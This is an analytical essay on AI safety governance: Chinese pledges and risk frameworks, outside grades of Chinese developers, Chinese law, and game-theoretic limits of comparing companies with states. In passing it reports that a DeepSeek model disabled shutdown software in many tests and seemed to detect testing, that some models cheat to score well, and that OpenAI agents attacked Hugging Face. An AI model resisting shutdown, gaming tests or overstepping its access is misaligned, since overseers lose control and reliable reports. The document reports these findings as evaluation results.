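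The Chinese framework differs most from the Seoul commitments in what a company must do after a bad test result. If testers found that a new model gives usable help with a nerve agent, and no available safeguard reliably prevented it, the Seoul commitments would require the company to hold the model back. Under the Chinese framework, the company would be expected to prevent misuse and have a procedure for handling the risk, but it would not be told to cancel the release.

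The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which leads the initiative, plans to check progress through company disclosures and tests. CAICT is under the industry ministry, so a company that ignored the pledge might worry about its standing with the government. The ministry also has a 41-member committee for AI standards, on which Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime have seats, according to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024). These companies can help turn voluntary promises into standards, or keep costly promises from becoming standards.

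More recent Chinese pledges have narrower subjects. In December 2025, eight platforms, including JD.com and Douyin, signed a six-point promise with Beijing's consumer association after a three-month investigation raised concerns about undisclosed AI-generated hosts and misleading marketing (MLex, *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps*, 2025). In July 2026, Baidu and other companies backed a pact on personal data in AI agents (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026).

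CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, followed in November with a convention on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Four mainly promote the technology, by connecting different companies' agents, making them compatible, spreading them through industry and widening access. The others cover trust, security, governance and users' rights. The two aims could conflict, because an agent that can easily reach other companies' systems can also damage them. Shared infrastructure could also improve safety if it required every agent to identify itself and keep a log.

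### A framework with thresholds

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, published a framework that specifies what should follow from a bad result. It has two thresholds, a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. A model below both is in the green zone, where routine deployment and monitoring are enough.

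For a biological threat, testers first ask what a model would add to an attack, given who might attempt it and how they would get access to the model. They then measure the relevant abilities. In one kind of test, they give the model a laboratory procedure with a planted mistake and compare its success at finding the mistake with that of human experts. A high score is concerning because a model that does as well as the experts might help a less skilled person rescue a failed experiment.

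If a model is in the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it, for example by limiting some functions to verified researchers. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied this approach to about 20 Chinese and Western models. It found that none had crossed a red line, but could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the findings were similar to those of Western developers. Models built to reason at length were generally more capable and less safe.

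The yellow-zone response is hard to apply to an open-weight model. The laboratory tested DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone could already download, so their developers could no longer control access. Developers would have to apply the framework before releasing the weights, and no rule requires DeepSeek or Alibaba to do so.

### Moonshot's rule for open weights

Before publishing its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, introduced in October 2026, Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks from the model's training. It wrote that it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures. Nobody has independently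 verified the scores.

Moonshot gave up some capability for safety, which is better evidence of commitment than a signature. But the new model still outperformed its predecessor at these attacks, and the rule has no fixed limit. If a rival releases a stronger hacking model, the frontier moves and Moonshot can publish a stronger one too. If the rival's model is available only to approved users, Moonshot could stay behind the frontier and still give the public a capability it did not have before.

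### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, but not Moonshot. Seven reviewers, including the head of a Beijing safety institute, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
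| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) |

"Existential safety" means preparing for AI that could threaten human survival. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall, and no company scored above a C+, so low grades are not limited to China.

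A common objection is that such an index rewards companies for publishing policies in English. The Future of Life Institute made part of this argument itself in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). It warned that it scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies have less need to govern themselves because the state already regulates them. The method has not changed much since. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public material and that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey.

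The grades partly support the objection. Z.ai and Alibaba came close to OpenAI's C and beat Meta's D- on "Current harms", which relies more than the other areas on tests of how models behave. They did much worse on risk assessment and governance, where a company gets credit mainly for what outsiders can see. However, language is probably a small part of the problem. Z.ai answered the survey and still received an F for risk assessment, and reviewers explicitly gave the Chinese companies some credit for their country's regulations.

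SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, counted published safety test results rather than giving overall grades. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm examined 857 releases from 2021 to September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Only 31 had a safety result for that specific model, and nine of those results were available by launch. No major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control for a frontier text model.

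The 3.6 percent figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. SemiAnalysis counted each size of a model separately, so a company that tested only the largest of eight versions would score one out of eight. It also warned against ranking companies by these shares and noted that companies may have run tests privately. It gave no comparable figure for American developers.

Testing the models directly avoids the problem of unpublished documents. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and found it safer than earlier V4 models. But when Fangcun warned the model that a shutdown was coming, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. That fell to 2 percent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent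 tests* adds that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

Moonshot's models have also done badly in one independent comparison, in which the US start-up Gray Swan measured how often models cheat to get a good score without completing the task. Open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were among the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of cases, so neither Chinese origin nor open weights fully explains the result.

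### What Chinese law requires

The other part of the objection, that state regulation replaces company policies, depends on what the state regulates. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators in China have had to register them with the government. AI Safety in China counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024 and compares the process to licensing. DeepSeek and Alibaba must comply with this requirement, the political and discrimination tests, and the labelling rules whether or not they sign a pledge.

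China's 2023 rules do not apply to models used only for internal research or to services offered only abroad. The country's other binding rules also mainly cover applications and their effects on users, according to SemiAnalysis. They do not require a developer to assess or publish a model's risks once the model becomes highly capable. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 warns of models that deceive their evaluators or acquire resources without permission, but it does not require this either.

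Chinese law therefore answers the objection for content and consumer protection, but not for biological weapons or loss of control, which makes the companies' deference to the state a problem. The index's reviewers described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the most advanced systems. The official idea of control also differs from the reviewers' idea. Chatham House argues that "human control" in China effectively means control by key party bodies, such as the internet regulator. A model can fully comply with a regulator's content rules and still give a user dangerous help with chemistry.

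Two other sets of rules come closer to addressing the risks of frontier models. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers could trigger that duty, but the rule was written for network security and would not cover many other AI accidents.

The second set, which China proposed on 16 October 2026, is still a draft and would place export controls on 23 AI technologies. It would ban the export of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* reports that most AI technology would remain exportable, with simpler licensing for open-source releases. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through a company's own servers, according to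 The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). That exemption makes some sense for safety, since developers keep more control over models they host.

Within a week of the proposal, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising overseas use. If China adopts the controls, officials could make something like Moonshot's voluntary rule a condition of release. Officials could also use the controls to protect China's commercial and military interests. The draft's references to critical infrastructure and the defence industry are consistent with either aim.

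### Whether the developers coordinate with one another

Developers in different non-Western countries seem to coordinate very little on safety. Chinese companies have signed common pledges at home, in an effort led by a ministry's institute. Indian companies signed pledges in New Delhi alongside mostly American ones. The Seoul commitments brought together Chinese, Emirati and South Korean developers, but each developer made its promise to the public rather than to the others, and none has to share test results with another signatory. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and India hosted the New Delhi one, so the pledges made there were not simply Western-hosted.

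Developers from different non-Western countries have not jointly organised a prominent safety pledge of their own. Their engineers may talk privately, and the companies would have good reasons not to publicise it. Competition is the simplest explanation for the lack of a joint pledge, because detailed test results can show rivals how a company trains its models. But American developers also compete, and some share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The level of trust between the governments and uncertainty about what Chinese companies may disclose abroad probably matter too.

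The developers already use one another's work. In September 2025, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If Alibaba found a way to make Qwen 2.5 ignore its safeguards, the Emirati developers would need to know, because their model might have the same weakness. Both sides could begin by agreeing to warn each other of such flaws before publishing them, and neither would have to accept the other's idea of harmful content.

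## Where the comparison between states and companies fails

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic asked for legal permission to discuss a slowdown with rival AI companies, but the United States and China would need no such permission to discuss one with each other. People who write about AI often use the behaviour of companies to predict that of states, or the reverse. The comparison explains quite well why either might wait for others to act first, but it is a poor guide to what would change their minds or how far their promises can be trusted.

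### The comparison at its strongest

OpenAI and Google are in a position much like that of the United States and China. They are rivals building something dangerous, and whoever moves first gains money or power. A serious accident would hurt everyone, but each rival would like the others to take the precautions.

The best-known source for the comparison is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, shapes what states do much as a market shapes what firms do. A firm that ignores a cheaper way of making its product loses customers to firms that adopt it, whatever its managers intend. States likewise tend to copy rivals whose methods succeed.

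Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, points out that Waltz hardly used the term "state of nature" and wrote that "states, especially big ones, are like major corporations". Many readers still think he was comparing states to individuals in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature. Tong thinks the comparison with firms also better explains how competition changes the states themselves.

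Models of AI races often don't specify who is racing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several "teams" compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The mathematics is the same whether a team is a company or a country.

The linear model with 11 states would have the same numbers if the actors were companies. When an actor shows restraint, it loses 10 and every actor, including itself, gains 3, so no actor does so alone and only a coalition of four is stable. The table shows the effect of making one assumption at a time more realistic.

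| Change to the model | Mainly true of | Agreement on restraint becomes |
|---|---|---|
| An authority can punish those who refuse | Companies | Easier, if the authority wants restraint |
| The law forbids some agreements between rivals | Companies | Harder |
| An actor can go out of business | Companies | Harder |
| Rivals can merge | Companies | Easier, or unnecessary |
| Actors can trade concessions on other subjects | States | Easier |
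| Actors care about security and standing | States | Harder, except for symbolic texts |
| Most signatories have no frontier developer | States | Easier to sign but worth less |

### A law above companies

A company that restrains itself alone pays 10 and gains 3, so it loses 7. If a government fined each company 8 for refusing, all 11 companies would prefer restraint. Each would gain a net 23, and nobody would pay the fine. No authority can impose such a fine on the United States or China, so a treaty between them has to make staying in worthwhile.

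Waltz recognised that governments limit competition between firms, for example through antitrust laws and advertising rules, and he thought that far fewer limits applied to states.

However, a government has to want restraint before it will impose it on companies. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. American developers had a government above them that could have imposed a common limit on frontier training, but it did not. In that respect, their position in 2026 was closer to that of states than it is in the model with a fine.

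### Competition law

Amodei made his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes three steps. Developers would first let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits. Finally, governments would extend that coordination to the rest of the world.

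The second step could include checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into computer systems at a certain rate, its developer would have to pass agreed safety tests before training it further. Companies might also limit how much computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems.

Amodei knew that this might be illegal and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Within hours, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money.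 The plaintiffs object only to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The suit relies on a distinction in American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If an agreement's only purpose is to limit output, courts condemn it without asking whether it had good effects, but if a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. Lawyers at Holland & Knight therefore think a court would treat a promise to slow down together very differently from joint safety research by companies that each set their own timetable.

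A safety motive may not do much to protect companies that agree to limit competition. An engineers' society stopped its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

Suppose each company in the model's coalition has a 10 percent chance of losing 30 in court. The expected loss is 3, so restraint now costs 13 instead of 10. Four members together gain only 12 from each act of restraint, which no longer covers the cost. The coalition would need a fifth company, which it can't get if only four are at the frontier.

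American officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, meaning that large companies could use the combination to keep out competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that smaller technology companies have similar doubts. BRICS leaders raised much the same worry in Rio when they objected to technical standards that shut out smaller firms.

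But competition law allows a good deal of safety work. In a 2014 policy statement, the FTC and the Justice Department assured companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies could probably warn one another about a jailbreak on similar terms, although, according to Mondaq, the statement does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. On the four-step scale of depth, the law is therefore less of an obstacle to exchanging information than to jointly limiting training.

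Antitrust specialists surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly favoured clearer guidance over an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One respondent recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, but the answer may not protect them for long. The department relaunched this programme in July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a reply it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, 2026).

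States can make agreements with one another that would be illegal for companies. Members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, have openly agreed to limit their output since the 1980s, and American courts have dismissed lawsuits over it. But states have no court to hold one another to these agreements. OPEC members often pump more than they promised, and OPEC cannot fine them.

If American developers never agree on a joint limit, fear of lawsuits may be the reason. In that case, their failure would be very weak evidence of whether the US and Chinese governments could agree on one.

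### Failure and merger

A company that pauses may run out of money while its rivals keep selling. If a pause brings a 5 percent chance of bankruptcy and the company values its survival at 200, the expected loss is 10. This raises the cost of restraint from 10 to 20, so the coalition needs seven members instead of four.

Bankruptcy can also remove the most cautious companies. If three developers pause and one fails, its promise ends, and a less cautious rival may hire its engineers. Waltz observed that few states die while many firms do. A country that falls behind in AI will almost certainly still exist in 20 years, so its government can wait longer for the benefits of cooperation. That makes agreement somewhat easier for states, at least when they do not fear for their security.

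Merger has the opposite effect. If four of the 11 companies merged, each act of restraint would still cost 10, but the merged company would receive four shares of the benefit, or 12, so it would restrain its developers without any agreement. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a related promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

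Part-ownership can have a similar but weaker effect. Microsoft holds about 27 percent of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, so it has a financial interest in what OpenAI does as well as in its own models. Governments cannot buy shares in one another, and few would give up their independence to reduce AI risk. But a merger between developers would leave fewer independent companies to check one another's claims, and competition authorities might block it.

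### Bargains across subjects

In the earlier example where only two of the 11 states had frontier developers, joint restraint made each of those two worse off by 4. Adding a trade deal worth 5 to each would leave both ahead by 1. States can make such bargains because they deal with one another on tariffs, minerals, visas and many other matters.

A trade deal gives a government a reason to keep an AI promise only if the deal depends on that promise. In September 2026, the United States and China announced tariff cuts alongside their AI dialogue, but neither government said it would withdraw the cuts if the dialogue failed. If they would have cut tariffs anyway, the cuts gave neither government a reason to restrain its developers.

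Companies can trade concessions on fewer subjects than states can. Google could offer OpenAI cheap computing power in return for delaying a model, but a court might treat this as evidence of an illegal agreement, because it would look much like paying a competitor to stay out of the market. Bargaining across subjects therefore helps states more than companies, although it also means that a dispute over another subject can threaten a promise about AI.

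### Security and standing

A government may care less about what AI earns than about whether a rival gets ahead. Suppose that when either of the two states with frontier developers holds back, 6 of the 10 it loses comes from falling behind the other. If both hold back, neither falls behind, so each loses only 4 and gains 6 in safety. Joint restraint then leaves each state 2 better off instead of 4 worse off.

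But cheating also brings a larger gain. A state that continues when the other holds back gains 3 in safety and 6 in advantage, for a total of 9, and the other loses 7. Both states would like an agreement, but each has a strong reason to break it.

Companies face a similar temptation, because a developer that pauses may lose customers to one that does not. But a company whose rival breaks an agreement can usually recover by winning customers back or perhaps by suing. A government that discovers too late that its rival has built a much better cyber weapon may have no comparable remedy. Governments will therefore want stronger proof of compliance before they agree, but the inspections that provide it could reveal military secrets. On balance, security concerns make deep agreements harder for states.

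Who is ahead also matters. According to Tom's Hardware, Amodei's essay mentioned wanting to widen the American lead over China. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a slowdown designed to keep it in second place. The state newspaper China Daily objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

Governments' desire for international standing makes shallow agreements easier to reach. A government that signs one may gain prestige, an invitation or a meeting in its capital, and it gives up almost nothing. A company can also sign for publicity, but its customers and investors may care more about whether its product works than whether it signed a declaration.

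### Signatories without developers

When OpenAI promises to test a model before release, the promise covers its own conduct. All 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments were likewise developing AI models. Most of WAICO's 38 signatories have no frontier developer, so when a state such as Lesotho signs the agreement, no frontier developer has to change anything.

Suppose all 38 promised restraint in the linear model, but only China had frontier developers. China would give up 10 and gain 3. The other 37 would gain 3 each, or 111 in total, without restraining anything. They would be right to welcome the agreement, but it would produce no more restraint than a promise by China alone.

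This makes an agreement much easier to sign, and it makes the number of signatures a poor measure of safety. The other 37 have more influence over China as customers or funders than as signatories.

### Three American commitments and their counterparts

Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

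The change closely follows the logic of the model. If a company that pauses loses 10 without a large lead but only 2 with one, its own safety benefit of 3 justifies pausing alone only when it has the lead. The condition is understandable for one company, but it would work badly as a common rule. At most one company can be well ahead of all the others, so at most one would have to pause, and none would have to in a close race, when developers are probably under the most pressure to hurry.

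States have made similar conditional promises about weapons. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan, but let each build more if ships built by an outside power threatened its security. A government using this exception at least had to notify the others and state how much more it needed. The AI texts that non-Western states have signed contain no such exception because they impose no duty to pause.

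In September, Anthropic committed to the first step of Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development, without waiting for anyone else. Under that step, Anthropic would give evaluators from an organisation such as METR much the same access as an employee. Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks, Holland & Knight reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

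Matching is attractive because each company can decide separately. It also reduces doubt about what rivals are doing, which may be enough to sustain restraint if each company is willing to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same. Matching carries less legal risk than a joint limit but may still carry some, because the plaintiffs in the September suit treat the executives' public replies to Amodei as part of an illegal agreement.

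Governments have also matched one another's commitments without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced Soviet cuts about a week later. There were no inspections, so outsiders could never fully confirm what happened to the Soviet weapons. Evaluators embedded with AI developers would make an AI promise easier to check, but neither the United States nor China has offered the other, or a neutral body, comparable access. The nearest thing so far is probably Bessent's expectation that the two countries would exchange testing methods.

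On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes its provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Although this looks much like a declaration between states on paper, the companies that signed it were dealing with a government that could later write the same measures into law or refuse to buy from a company that ignored them. The UN Secretary-General can invite governments to a meeting but has no such powers over them. A better counterpart would be a large buyer such as India asking several foreign developers to accept the same auditor as a condition of public contracts.

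The president's signature does not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust suits. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it legal. If the accord led to joint limits on development, the companies would probably still need an antitrust waiver.

### When the state and the developer are not separate

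The comparison can also fail when a state controls the company, because it treats them as separate actors. The Technology Innovation Institute, which builds the UAE's Falcon models, is a research body of the Abu Dhabi government. The Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and India's BharatGen project are also state-backed.

Counting signatures exaggerates the amount of agreement when a state controls the developer that signs. At the Seoul summit in 2024, the UAE joined the ministerial statement, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute signed the companies' commitments. These look like separate promises from a government and a developer, but the same authorities in Abu Dhabi could keep or abandon both.

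Ownership also changes who bears the losses from restraint. Suppose restraint causes losses of 10, of which a private developer bears 8 and its government bears 2 in taxes and influence. A government that counted only its own losses would impose restraint even if no other state did, because it would gain 3 in safety. If it owned the developer, it would bear all 10 and refuse. Real governments also worry about private companies' profits and listen to their lobbyists, so ownership usually makes less difference than in this example.

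Fines also work less well against a state-owned developer. If a state owns 75 percent of the company, three quarters of any fine comes out of the state's own share, and the other owners lose only the remaining quarter. A government could still dismiss the managers, which may worry them more than a fine, but it might have approved the conduct it was punishing.

State control can make an international agreement easier to carry out. If Beijing and Washington agreed on a release test, Chinese officials could probably make Chinese developers apply it faster than Congress could pass a law. Chinese developers might also face less risk under American competition law. In 2021 an American appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices. Courts might treat a slowdown ordered by Beijing similarly, while an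 American company that joined it voluntarily could still be sued.

State control over a developer also makes the developer's promises less useful as independent evidence. If a state-owned laboratory reports that its model passed a test, a foreign government has little more reason to believe it than if the state had announced the result itself. An outside evaluator would help, as long as the state could not choose which results to release.

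Most cases are somewhere in between. Alibaba and DeepSeek are private companies with their own commercial interests, but they have to satisfy Chinese regulators. The US government also sometimes directs private developers, as in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. It therefore helps to ask who controls each decision. Alibaba, for example, may decide on its own how to price a model but need official approval to release the weights abroad.

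### What the comparison can safely be used for

A defender of the comparison could reply that its main prediction holds despite these differences. Both states and companies would like others to bear the burden of restraint, and there is good evidence that both feel this pressure. Huamani reports that senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" in a statement they signed in July 2026. Anthropic's February policy is also hard to explain without that pressure.

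The reply is right about the direction of the pressure, but it is too strong if it means that nobody will act alone. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators before any rival had promised to do the same. Both companies had reasons of their own, such as avoiding another accident or reassuring customers and regulators. In the model, an actor would restrain itself without an agreement if its private benefit from doing so were more than 7. States can have private reasons too. China might test its models more carefully just to protect its hospitals and banks.

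The comparison is therefore most useful early in an analysis, for identifying who would bear the burden of a safety rule and who would benefit without sharing it. It can't predict how many states will join or which remedy will work. A lesson from companies should apply to states only if it doesn't depend on a court, a regulator or the risk of bankruptcy. If embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic made each company more willing to believe the other's safety claims, governments could reasonably learn from that, because the result would come from better information. Washington and Beijing would learn almost nothing about how to trust each other if the companies behaved well only because they feared a lawsuit.
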